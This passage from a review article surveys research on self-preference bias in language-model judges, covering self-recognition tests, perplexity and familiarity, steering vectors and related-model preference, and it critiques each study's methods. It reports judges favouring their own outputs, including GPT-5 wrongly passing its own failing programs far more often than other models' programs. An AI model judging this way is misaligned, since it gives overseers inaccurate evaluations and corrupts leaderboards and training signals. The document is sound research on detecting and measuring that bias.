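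*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov et al., 2024) reports a broader test with a different result. The test was adapted from the security questions that companies use to identify customers. Ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and two Llama 3 models, each wrote questions meant to help a model tell its own answer from another's. One question asked for an invented entity with three unique powers. All ten models then answered a sample of the questions without being told what they were for. The researchers removed answers that named a model or its developer, then asked each model to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

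Choosing from five answers is harder than choosing from two, so Davidson and colleagues needed a common scale. They assumed that a model gives every answer a random score and picks the highest. Scores for other models' answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, while scores for its own answer have mean X and the same variance. X measures recognition. With two answers,

accuracy = Φ(X / √2)

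where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model with X = 0 is guessing. A model that picks its own answer from two 70% of the time has an X of about 0.74, and the same X predicts an accuracy of about 41% with five answers, where guessing would give 20%. For many of the models, the converted results from the different formats were close together.

Some models scored above chance on this scale and some below it. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude 3 Opus's only about 30% of the time. GPT-3.5 would have scored near 50% if it had been unable to tell the two answers apart, so it could distinguish them but usually attributed the wrong one to itself.

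Weaker models repeatedly identified stronger models' answers as their own, and the models' choices implied a ranking similar to public leaderboards, with GPT-4 as the clear exception. When Davidson and colleagues instead asked which answer the model preferred, the overall pattern stayed the same. They conclude that the models were choosing the answer that seemed best, regardless of which model wrote it. They suggest that training on human preferences, which rewards a model for producing answers people rate highly, might lead it to treat any good answer as its own. However, they had no independent measure of answer quality, and they describe this explanation as conjecture.

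High recognition accuracy often depended on verbal habits. Llama 3 70B tended to compliment the user before answering, and Claude 3 Opus often began with a mild refusal before complying. With answers limited to 100 words, Claude 3 Opus identified its own answer 62% of the time when the answer had no such features and 82% when it had such an opening. For Llama 3 70B, accuracy rose from 67% to 88% when the answer contained a refusal. A series of well-chosen questions might therefore identify some models reliably, but no more than five of the ten models exceeded 70% accuracy on any single question.

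The results for news summaries mostly fit the same explanation. GPT-4, the strongest of the three models, seemed to recognise its own summaries best, while the weaker models failed to distinguish theirs from those of stronger models. Human summaries were the easiest to tell apart from the models' own, and every model preferred its own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a human. It fits less well that GPT-4 distinguished its summaries from Llama 2's no more easily than from GPT-3.5's, although Llama 2 was the weakest of the three.

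### Claiming a single text

Panickssery and colleagues also showed the models one text at a time, with nothing to compare it with, and asked them to answer yes or no to whether they had written it. All three models recognised their own text less well this way. Only GPT-4 could still distinguish its own summaries from others with any real success, and it was strongly biased towards answering no, even for summaries it had written. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 answered yes too often.

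*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, on prompts for stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then judged every text in two tasks. In one, it answered yes or no to whether it had written the text, and in the other it named the author from a list of all ten models.

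Since each model wrote only a tenth of the texts, always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time. The models' average accuracy was 82.1% on short texts and 72.3% on long ones. Most models nearly always answered "no", but GLM-4.5 labelled almost half of the texts as its own. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled far more of the long texts as its own than of the short ones. The F1 score, which is high only when a model identifies most of its own texts and mislabels few others as its own, was below 30% for every model.

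In the naming task, accuracy was between 10% and 11%, compared with 10% for guessing. The models named a GPT or Claude model in 94.0% of their answers about short texts and 97.7% about long ones, although these families had written only 40% of the texts. At least half of the ten models never named themselves. GPT-4.1 named itself every time, so it identified all of its own texts correctly without distinguishing them from others.

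Some models' written reasoning helps explain these results. Several associated good writing with GPT and Claude, much as the weaker models in the security-question test picked the better answers as their own. GPT-5 cited "not merely X but Y" as a sign that Claude had written a text, but the text was by Gemini, which used "not merely" more than any other model. GPT-5 also rejected "gpt-5" as an invented name because it had no record of such a release. In another case it leaned towards "no" on the grounds that claiming authorship without certainty would be wrong.

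These last two failures concern names and caution rather than the ability to recognise a style. When Bai and colleagues asked the models "Who are you?", all but GLM-4.5 correctly identified their own family. Identifying the family should be enough to avoid most errors in the naming task, though GPT-5 would still have had to distinguish itself from two other GPT models. The researchers acknowledge that developers may have trained commercial models not to claim authorship.

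Bai and colleagues infer that recognition is not the main cause of self-preference, and suggest that familiar stylistic patterns are a more plausible cause. This inference goes further than their data, because they did not measure whether the ten models preferred their own texts, and so could not show that any model preferred its own text without recognising it. They also argue that a model must recognise its own text to prefer it, which is not true under Panickssery and colleagues' definition.

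### How the format affects the result

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers turn a model's output into a score. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.10 after each of its own texts and 0.05 after each text by someone else. It will answer "no" every time. Bai and colleagues count written answers, so in their test the model would score 90% and appear unable to recognise its own text. Panickssery and colleagues divide the first probability by the sum of the two, so it would score 0.10 / 0.15, or 0.67. A test that counted how often "yes" was more likely after the model's own text would give it 100%.

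GPT-4's results are an example. It almost never answered "yes" when asked whether a summary was its own, but on XSUM it gave "yes" a higher probability for its own summaries than for human ones, which produced an adjusted score of 0.71. Against GPT-3.5's summaries, the score was only 0.53.

Recognition therefore also depends on whose text the model must tell apart from its own. The news-summary experiments included human authors, while the two tests with contrary findings compared models only with other models. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) examined this difference in one small model, using four sets of texts that included news summaries and continuations of documents. (This is Nina Panickssery, not Arjun Panickssery, who led the news-summary study.) At first the model could tell its own text from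 human text in all four sets, and from other models' text in all but the continuations.

Much of the model's success at recognising its own text came from length, because its texts were often longer than the others. When Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all the texts to equal length, the model could still tell its own text from human text, but it lost most or all of its ability to distinguish it from other chat models' text. This seriously limits the argument that self-recognition causes self-preference, because most comparisons on leaderboards and in training are between models.

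The model also had some success with single texts. "Yes" was more likely after the model's own text than after a human's in 57.2% and 61.0% of comparisons on the two news collections, 65.8% on continuations, and 52.3% on answers about Wikipedia articles. The last figure was not clearly above chance. The base model, the version of Llama 3 before its training as a chat assistant, scored between 48.5% and 50.3%. Ackerman and Panickssery take this as evidence that the chat model learned its own style from exposure to its outputs during that training. But base models are also worse at answering direct questions, which could account for some of the gap.

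A model may also hold information about a text's source that does not appear in its answer. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, asked three models with about 8 billion parameters whether they had written single texts, and average accuracy ranged from 39% to 49%. The researchers then looked at the final hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its next token. For texts by the model and for texts by one other author, they found the main directions along which these states vary. They assigned a new text to whichever set of directions captured more of its hidden state:

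own text if ‖Vₛᵀh‖ > ‖Vₒᵀh‖

Here h is the hidden state, and Vₛ and Vₒ contain the main directions for the model's own texts and the other author's texts, respectively. Average accuracy rose to 83% for Qwen3-8B, 66% for Llama-3.1-8B and 88% for a DeepSeek model of similar size. Qwen3-8B's hidden states distinguished its own texts from human ones with 99.5% accuracy, but from Llama's with only 66% accuracy.

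Zhou and colleagues describe this as an awareness that the model fails to express, but the result shows only that the hidden states contain information about style. The researchers sorted the texts themselves, using labelled examples, and the hidden states of Qwen3-8B also separated human text from ChatGPT text, neither of which was its own. The result does not show that the model represents one of those styles as its own, or that a judge uses the information when it compares quality.

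### Training a model to recognise itself

To test the second premise, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick their own summaries from pairs, using up to 500 articles for training and the other 500 for testing. They then asked the trained models which summary they had written and which they preferred. They also trained versions on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, to check whether training on any task would have the same effect.

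The results below are for GPT-3.5. Each cell gives the recognition score followed by the preference score. Each trained version was tested on the same collection it was trained on.

| What GPT-3.5 learned to choose | XSUM | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.54 / 0.58 | 0.48 / 0.43 |
| Its own summary, 10 examples | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.59 / 0.49 |
| Its own summary, 500 examples | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.96 / 0.97 |
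| The longer summary | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.17 / 0.19 |
| The summary with more vowels | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.18 / 0.17 |
| The more readable summary | 0.41 / 0.40 | 0.62 / 0.63 |
| Always "1" | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 |

Preference rose almost linearly with recognition. The effect also carried over between datasets. After training on 500 XSUM examples, GPT-3.5 scored 0.74 for recognition and 0.75 for preference on CNN/DailyMail, whose summaries differ from XSUM's in length and layout.

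The two scores were also related for individual summaries. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On XSUM, τ between GPT-3.5's confidence that it had written a summary and its preference for that summary was 0.41 before training and 0.74 after training on 500 examples. τ was positive for every version of both models.

The Llama 2 results support the premise much less. The paper states that both models exceeded 90% recognition after 500 examples, but its results table lists scores between 0.45 and 0.79 for Llama 2. More training did not reliably raise its scores. On CNN/DailyMail, Llama 2 scored 0.80 for recognition and 0.91 for preference after two XSUM examples, and 0.79 for both after 500. The clear rise in both scores therefore comes from one model, GPT-3.5, on one kind of task.

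Another problem is that the recognition and preference prompts have the same format. Both show an article and two summaries and require a "1" or a "2" as the answer. Training on the recognition prompt could therefore have taught GPT-3.5 to choose summaries in its own style whenever it saw a prompt in this format. Its preference score would then rise even if recognition had no influence on its judgement of quality. In the fully trained versions the two scores are almost identical, as they would be if the model treated the two prompts as the same question.

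### Other explanations for the link

The control versions were meant to support the third premise. If the training process itself had distorted the relationship, models trained on vowels or readability might have moved off the line. These models stayed on it, which Panickssery and colleagues take as evidence against a confounder.

Their results allow another explanation. After training to choose the longer summary, GPT-3.5 gave its own CNN/DailyMail summaries a probability of only 0.17 when asked which summary it had written, and 0.19 when asked which it preferred. Most likely its own summaries were usually shorter, and it kept choosing the longer one whatever the question was. This is direct evidence that a rule learned for one question can spread to others. The same effect could produce the linear relationship between recognition and preference in the recognition-trained models, even if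 recognition does not cause preference. The controls that always answered "1" provide little evidence either way, because averaging over both orders of the summaries gives them a score of 0.50 on any question.

Panickssery and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that if a model recognises its own text by its length, length is the means of recognition rather than a rival explanation for the preference. That is reasonable if the model uses length to identify the text as its own and favours it for being its own. But a judge that prefers long answers, whoever wrote them, would also choose its own if they were long, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell these cases apart.

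Causation could also run the other way, with a model claiming the summaries it already considers better. Panickssery and colleagues tested one version of this by checking whether recognition training had improved the summaries the models wrote, and found that it had not. After they excluded runs whose output had broken down, judges gave the new summaries an average preference of 0.46 against those from the original models. This shows that better writing did not cause the rise in recognition. The test does not address the behaviour Davidson and colleagues report, in which a model shown two existing texts claims the better one.

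Panickssery and colleagues also ran an experiment that needed no training. They labelled each summary with a source, sometimes correctly and sometimes with the labels swapped, and asked the judge which summary it preferred. On XSUM, both judges preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own. GPT-4's preference for its own summary was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped ones, and GPT-3.5's fell from 0.61 to 0.46. The swap made little difference on CNN/DailyMail, where GPT-4's preference fell from 0.94 to 0.89 and GPT-3.5's from 0.46 to 0.40.

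Without labels, Llama 2's score for preferring its own summaries was about 0.5 on both XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. With labels, the score was about the same whether they were right or wrong, at 0.82 and 0.83 on XSUM and 0.97 on CNN/DailyMail. Neither recognition of its own text nor a preference for its own name explains why adding labels of either kind raised the score so much.

The XSUM result shows that telling a judge who wrote a text can change its verdict. Later label experiments examine this effect in more detail. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary judging, where the prompt contains no names and the judge would have to infer the author from the text. The judge may also have taken the label "GPT-4" as a sign of quality, since GPT-4 was the strongest model in the comparison.

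Panickssery and colleagues write that "the correlation doesn't by itself prove the causal hypothesis" and that full validation would need tools for examining a model's internal workings that did not yet exist. They also limit their claim to models as a whole, proposing that a model better able to recognise its own text shows a stronger preference for it. Their control experiments do not settle whether a judge prefers a particular summary because it recognises that summary. One test they propose is to paraphrase a model's text until the model no longer recognises it, then see whether the preference disappears.

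They also did not control for the quality of the summaries. Their indirect evidence of bias is that the preference scores of two models judging the same pairs add up to more than one, so on some pairs each model must prefer its own summary. Roytburg and colleagues used stand-in answers as a control and found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed no excess preference for their own losing summaries. The training experiments may therefore explain a preference that was not clearly a bias in the untrained models. The main alternative explanation to recognition is familiarity, since a judge might favour text that it finds easy to predict, whoever wrote it.

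### What happens inside the model

Some of the missing tools now exist for small models. Ackerman and Panickssery looked for a pattern of internal activity in Llama3-8b-Instruct that accompanies claims of authorship. They chose 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a person, for which the model had correctly identified both authors. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers passed from layer to layer, and subtracted the average for the human texts from the average for the model's texts to get a direction in the space of activations. They then removed the components associated with answers such as "yes" or "A", so that the direction would not merely encode those words.

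Adding this direction to the activations around layer 16, near the middle of the network, made the model claim any text as its own, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any text. At the best settings, this worked on every text in the test. Completely removing the direction lowered the share of texts the model claimed from about 50% to under 30%, regardless of who had written them. This did not affect the model's answers to unrelated questions with the same answer format, so the direction does not simply represent agreement.

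The researchers also added the direction only while the model was reading a particular text, leaving the activations at the answer position unchanged. This made the model more likely to claim to have written that text, and when it saw two texts, the change could make it switch its choice. Removing the direction from the texts had a much weaker effect, lowering the probability of the correct answer in only 53% to 58% of trials, so the model must also use other information about style.

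The texts that matched the direction most strongly were cheerful and conversational, while those that matched its opposite were unpleasant or highly technical. Chat training roughly encourages the first kind and discourages the second. Such a direction would respond to text from any well-mannered assistant, which fits the finding that the model could tell its own text from people's but hardly from other chat models'. This also makes recognition hard to separate from approval, because the same features may lead a model to identify a text as its own and to rate it highly.

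Ackerman and Panickssery also tested whether the model could be recognising its own texts by their perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. Its own texts had much lower perplexity than human ones, but its answers correlated only weakly with perplexity (0.16 or less). The model judged authorship rather than quality in these experiments, so they do not show whether the direction affects preference. A more direct test of the causal argument would add the direction to one of two texts while the model judges which is better.

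Larger models may have another way to identify their own output. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) cites self-recognition among earlier evidence that models have some access to their own states, and examines a related ability in Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey asked a model to say the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word, and the model normally replied that it was an accident.

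Lindsey then repeated the conversation but added a pattern representing "bread" to the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the reply. This time, Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intended and sometimes invented a reason for it. Adding a pattern for a different word, or adding the "bread" pattern after the reply, did not have the same effect. The model seems to check a word against its earlier internal state, as well as judging whether the word looks like something it would say. Of the Claude models tested, Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the strongest effect, but Lindsey describes such abilities as highly unreliable.

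Recognising a text through introspection is different from recognising its style. Under Lindsey's definition, a model shows introspection only if it could not have reached the same answer by reading its own output, which rules out identifying a text by its length or phrasing. The mechanism also depends on internal states from earlier in the same conversation. Most self-preference experiments give the judge its text in a new prompt, where those states no longer exist, so it can recognise the text only by reading it. A model that reviews its work in the conversation where it wrote it could use both the earlier states and the text.

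## Preference for text that is easy to predict

Familiarity could lead a judge to favour its own text without recognising it. Language models tend to write text that they can easily predict, so a judge that rates predictable text highly will also rate its own text highly.

### Perplexity

Perplexity turns predictability into a number. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₍<t₎))

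where p(xₜ | x₍<t₎) is the probability the model gives to token t after reading the question and the tokens before it. This is the same as multiplying the n probabilities, taking the nth root and inverting the result. Suppose a model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. Their product is 0.1, and the perplexity is 0.1 to the power −1/4, or about 1.8. If the third token had a probability of only 0.05, the product would be 0.01 and the perplexity about 3.2, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing evenly among three tokens each time.

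A model writes by drawing tokens from these same probabilities. For long texts by an author with writing habits q, read by a model with probabilities p, the average is

average log perplexity = H(q) + D(q, p)

H(q) is the author's entropy, or how varied the author's word choices are. D(q, p) is the extra surprise caused by differences between the author and the model. It is never negative, and it is zero when the model scores its own text under the prompt that produced it. A model's own text therefore usually has low perplexity, but not always the lowest, because an author who relies on stock phrases has a small H(q) and can be easier to predict than the model.

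### Judges and low-perplexity text

The main evidence for familiarity comes from Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, each with a user's question, answers from two models and a human vote. Eight of the models that had written answers also served as judges. They were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and six smaller open models, including Vicuna-13B. The bias measure compares how often the judge agrees with people when they prefer its answer and when they prefer the rival's:

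bias = P(judge picks itself | people prefer its answer) − P(judge picks the rival | people prefer the rival's)

This score equals E + U − 1 in the notation used earlier for earned and unearned rates. GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.52. It agreed with people on 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs in which they preferred its answer (94.5%), but on only 118 of the 278 in which they preferred the rival's (42.4%). Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B also showed a clear bias, while three of the other open models had slightly negative scores.

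The score of 0.52 probably overstates GPT-4's bias. People preferred its answers in 88% of these pairs, so if 5% of all votes were mistakes, a judge that was always right would still get a bias score of about 0.36.

To test the role of familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues calculated each judge's perplexity for both answers and grouped the pairs by the difference. Within each group, they compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the first answer. Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Koala-13B and a 12-billion-parameter model from Open Assistant all favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. This preference was similarly strong whether or not one of the answers was their own. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured low perplexity more than people did, even though they had written none of the answers.

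This analysis leaves out GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because the researchers could not obtain perplexities from it. They suggest that its preference often came from its policies for how to answer. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4's answer opened with a caution that it could not see the user's surroundings and then gave a list, while GPT-3.5's answer began with the list. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. The caution may have made the answer more predictable to GPT-4, or GPT-4 may have applied a standard that treats such cautions as part of a good answer.

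The results are also correlational, and perplexity leaves much of a judge's behaviour unexplained. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual judge, on pairs of answers in the same or different languages. The judge's preferences correlated with the difference in log perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, which corresponds to 9% to 16% of the variation in those preferences. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

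### Telling familiarity from recognition

The familiarity and recognition explanations predict different results when a judge compares its own text with another author's text of equal quality and equal perplexity. If familiarity causes the bias, the judge should have no preference. If recognition causes it, the judge should still prefer its own text, but only while it identifies that text as its own. In practice the two causes are hard to separate, because the stylistic habits that make a text recognisable also make it predictable to its author.

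Chae and colleagues had judges score sets of story elements chosen from a fixed pool, and they treat the result as evidence against familiarity as an explanation. They argue that each model has its own pattern of choices and so should have found its own selections the most familiar, yet the average preference was close to zero after controls. But none of the judges had written the sentences in the pool, and the researchers shuffled their order, so a selection may have been no easier to predict for the model that made it than for any other judge. If so, familiarity with wording would also predict this result. Their other experiment is harder to explain this way, because judges changed their scores for an identical selection when only the stated author changed.

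*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested both explanations on tasks with verifiable results. The judges gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether an output met a single requirement. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the requirement was passing a particular test. The researchers divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failed programs by the rate at which it wrongly passed failed programs from other model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

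For nine judges with public weights, the researchers sorted the programs into quarters by perplexity. In the most predictable quarter, the ratio was 1.48, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.61. Some self-preference therefore remained among relatively predictable programs, though a judge's own programs could still have been the most predictable in that quarter. The same analysis on IFEval, which checks whether responses follow instructions such as "no commas", gave a ratio of 0.94 and no clear bias.

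Pombal and colleagues also asked the judges which outputs they had written. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for programs that the judge correctly claimed and 0.72 for those it did not. On IFEval, the difference was small, at 1.16 and 1.09. The LiveCodeBench result is consistent with judges favoring programs they recognize as their own. But if models claim whatever seems good to them, as Davidson and colleagues found, a judge that wrongly believes a program works could be more likely both to claim it and to pass it.

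### Rewriting text to hide its author

Editing texts can give stronger evidence than sorting existing ones. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) edited answers to make it harder for judges to recognise their own. Their main task was QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Each answer gave a chosen option and a short justification. They kept pairs in which exactly one option was correct and discarded verdicts that changed when the two answers swapped places.

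When a separate model, Llama-3.3-70B, replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms, all five main judges became less likely to prefer their own wrong answers. The table gives the results for four other judges, with the unearned rate calculated from their reported accuracy on questions they had answered wrongly.

| Judge | Unearned rate, before and after | Recognition accuracy, before and after |
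|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 73.2% / 66.5% | 8.3% / 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 71.2% / 67.8% | 67.0% / 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.7% / 68.6% | 76.2% / 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% / 36.1% | 46.2% / 42.8% |

Mahbub and Feng attribute the fall in unearned preference mainly to weaker recognition, and they report a correlation of 0.63 between recognition and preference on questions the judge had failed. The table fits this explanation less well. Mistral-Small-24B almost never identified its own answers, yet it preferred its own wrong answers 73% of the time. Its rate of unearned preference also fell the most, although its recognition barely changed.

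The edits could also have lowered the judges' preference for the answers by making them worse. Thirty hired annotators compared the original and edited versions of 500 answers and found no detectable difference in quality. The same edits also affected the judges less when they compared answers by two other models. This rules out a large general loss of quality, but it does not show that recognition caused the effect. In the four-token example above, replacing a word with a less likely synonym raised the perplexity from 1.8 to 3.2. The experiment was inspired by methods for detecting machine-written text, which rely on such edits raising a model's perplexity more for its own text than for other text. A preference for familiar text would therefore also lead to a larger effect on the judge's own answers, and the researchers did not measure perplexity.

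In a second experiment, the judge paraphrased the rival's answer to bring its style closer to the judge's own. If judges preferred their own style, whether because they recognised it or because it was easy to predict, this should have reduced the bias. Instead, both recognition and unearned preference rose. Mahbub and Feng conclude that, without a difference in style, the judge chose the answer it agreed with. Alternatively, a judge whose own answer was wrong may have paraphrased the correct one badly, and the annotators' quality check did not cover these paraphrases.

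Style still influenced the stronger judges when it conflicted with belief. In a further test, the judge wrote a justification for the rival's correct option, and the rival wrote one for the judge's wrong option. The three larger judges, including DeepSeek-V3, became more likely to choose the correct option when it came with their own wording. The two smaller judges became less likely to choose it.

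Mahbub and Feng also had a third model restyle code written by Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B without changing what it did, and they discarded rewrites that gave different outputs in testing. When Llama-3.3-70B had failed a task that GPT-3.5 solved, it chose GPT-3.5's program 22.7% of the time before the change and 54.5% after it. It recognised its own program in 13.6% of these pairs before the change and 14.3% after it. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 22 programs, so the result is uncertain, but it suggests that a change of style can reduce the preference without a measured loss of recognition.

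These results agree with *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which describes self-preference as small, varied and largely due to style. It remains unclear whether style matters because it identifies the author or because it is familiar to the judge. Hiding the style with synonym edits also does not always help. When the questions that the judge had answered correctly are included, the edits raised accuracy by 5.35% for Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it by 2.80% for DeepSeek-V3.

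### Steering the judge's activations

Researchers can also change the judge's internal activations instead of the text. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this to Llama-3.1-8B while it compared its own summaries of XSUM news articles with GPT-3.5's. A majority vote of three other models determined the gold labels.

They built steering vectors, which are directions added to the model's activations, in two ways. One was the average difference in activations between unbiased and biased verdicts. The other was optimised to raise the probability of GPT-3.5's summary in cases where Llama had wrongly preferred its own. The table shows how many verdicts each method reversed when the prompt did not say which model wrote each summary, with fine-tuning on the gold labels as a comparison.

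| Method | Unearned votes for itself | Earned votes for itself | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

A useful correction would have a high number in the first column and low numbers in the others. The averaged vector mostly pushed the judge towards GPT-3.5's summary, whether or not it was better. The optimised vector overturned about half of the judge's correct verdicts of both kinds. Fine-tuning reversed fewer of the unearned votes but overturned far fewer correct verdicts.

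Barzdukas and colleagues interpret the 97% as evidence that the model represents self-preference at least partly as a single direction. But they derived the vectors from verdicts, with no measure of recognition or perplexity, so the direction could represent authorship, familiarity or a bias against GPT-3.5's style. The gold labels are also least reliable for the supposedly unearned votes, which matter most to this result. In a check of 283 decisions, people agreed with the labels 80.2% of the time overall but only 43.8% of the time on those votes. By human standards, more than half of them may have been correct before the steering reversed them.

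### Comparing answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove quality from the comparison. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. They then calculated

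bias = share of pairs in which the judge picks itself in both orders − baseline

The baseline uses pairs of equally good answers by two other models. It is the share of pairs in which the judge picks a designated answer whichever answer is shown first.

Eight judges had a positive bias, nine had a negative bias, and three had a bias near zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest bias, at 0.307, choosing itself 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −0.229. Seven judges performed poorly even on pairs with a large difference in quality. Of the other 13, six had a bias above 0.08 and four had a bias below −0.08.

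The negative results are hard to explain if judges simply prefer familiar text, because nearly every model should find its own text easy to predict. Either familiarity has little effect on those judges or something else outweighs it. However, GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the margin for treating two answers as equal. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrated Claude's answers, for example, Claude could have been right to prefer its rivals' answers.

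Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to remove general preferences for style or length, but it seems unable to. Their definition counts each pair of outside answers twice, once with each answer as the designated one. The baseline should therefore be half the rate at which the judge gives consistent verdicts, regardless of which style it prefers. A judge that prefers short answers and also writes them would show a positive bias even if authorship had no effect on its verdicts. The measure includes any preference for familiar wording and can't separate it from the judge's recognition of its own answers.

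The researchers also had the judge choose the better answer on each of relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding, instead of choosing an overall winner. This reduced the bias in all four high-bias judges they tested, by 31.5% on average and by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat. Because the answers did not change, this suggests that the influence of a familiar or recognisable style depends partly on the question the judge has to answer.

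### Whether familiar text is better text

A preference for low-perplexity text is not necessarily a bias. Training lowers a model's perplexity on large amounts of human writing and on answers that people liked, so text with high perplexity may be clumsy, irrelevant or wrong. *Who Judges Matters* finds that controlling for likelihood reduces same-family preference by 61%, but notes that familiarity may capture quality that a judge values.

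Comparison with human ratings partly tests whether judges favor low perplexity only because it is a sign of quality. If so, they should reward it about as much as people do, but the judges Wataoka and colleagues tested rewarded it more. Mistaken human votes could again make an accurate judge look biased. If the more predictable answer is better in 80% of pairs and people vote wrongly 15% of the time, people will choose it in only 71% of pairs, while a perfectly accurate judge will choose it in 80%. Such errors are unlikely to explain the result for Vicuna-7B, which was hardly a more reliable judge than people, but they are a more serious concern for stronger models.

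Verified answers avoid this problem because a failed program is wrong however well it reads. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own programs on 128 of the 337 tests they had failed, or 38%. That was about 20 times its average rate of 1.9% for models from other families. Pombal and colleagues found that stronger models make mistakes that are harder for any judge to detect, which explains much of the gap. When they considered only tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own program, with a confidence interval from 3.1 to 12.8.

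A judge may still prefer its own verified wrong answer because the claim is familiar. Perplexity depends on what a text claims as well as how it is worded. The misreading that leads a model to a wrong answer will probably also make that answer easy for it to predict, and a paraphrase that keeps the claim will not remove that advantage. This could explain why Mahbub and Feng's judges returned to their own wrong answers once the wording was alike. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against familiarity with wording than against familiarity in general. To separate familiarity from authorship, an experiment would need to compare two wrong answers that make the same mistake and are equally predictable to the judge, only one of which the judge wrote.

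## Preference for related models

Judges often evaluate text by related models, as GPT-4 did on the original Arena-Hard leaderboard. If a judge favours its own text because of its wording or content, it may also favour a related model's text that has the same features. Same-family preference is the extra favour a judge shows to other models in its family, meaning models from one developer that share architecture, training data or training methods.

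### Four relations between judge and author

| Relation | Example | What the two models share |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o scores an answer by GPT-4o | Everything except the prompt |
| Same family | Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores an answer by Claude v2 | A developer, and probably some data and training methods |
| One trained on the other's output | GPT-4o writes training examples for a small model, then scores that model's answers | The judge's style, and possibly its mistakes |
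| Unrelated but alike | A Qwen model scores a Llama model that tends to give the same answers | Behaviour, with no known common source |

The word "self" fits the first row, at least in the empirical sense that Panickssery and colleagues gave it. It does not fit Claude 3.5 Sonnet judging Claude v2, because the two models have different parameters. A small model trained on the judge's output may write more like the judge than another model from the judge's developer does, so "self" loosely describes the small model's text, though not the model. The word doesn't fit unrelated models at all, and any preference for their output must come from what the text contains.

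The two main explanations for self-preference imply different results for related models. If a judge favours text that it recognises as its own, the preference should drop sharply for every other author, unless the judge mistakes a related model's text for its own. If it favours familiar text, the preference should decline gradually as authors become less like the judge. In practice, the types of relation between models overlap, and developers seldom disclose whether one of their models learned from another's output, so researchers usually have to sort models by name and developer.

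### Adjusting for quality with human scores

A judge may give related models high scores because their answers are good, rather than because it is biased. To separate these explanations, *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' scores with human ones. The study used nine models: three versions of Claude and two each from the GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral families. Each model answered 596 prompts and then scored all 5,364 answers on six qualities, such as completeness and faithfulness. Three trained raters scored every answer on the same scales.

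The researchers fitted a regression of the form

judge's score = constant + judge's severity + β·(human score) + γ·(own answer) + λ·(answer by a relative) + effect of the quality being scored

Here β shows how closely the judge follows the human raters, γ is the extra score it gives its own answers, and λ is the extra score it gives answers by other models in its family. Suppose β is 0.8, the constant terms add up to 0.15, γ is 0.02 and λ is 0.01. If the human raters gave three answers 0.90 each, the judge would give 0.87 to an unrelated model's answer, 0.88 to a related model's and 0.89 to its own.

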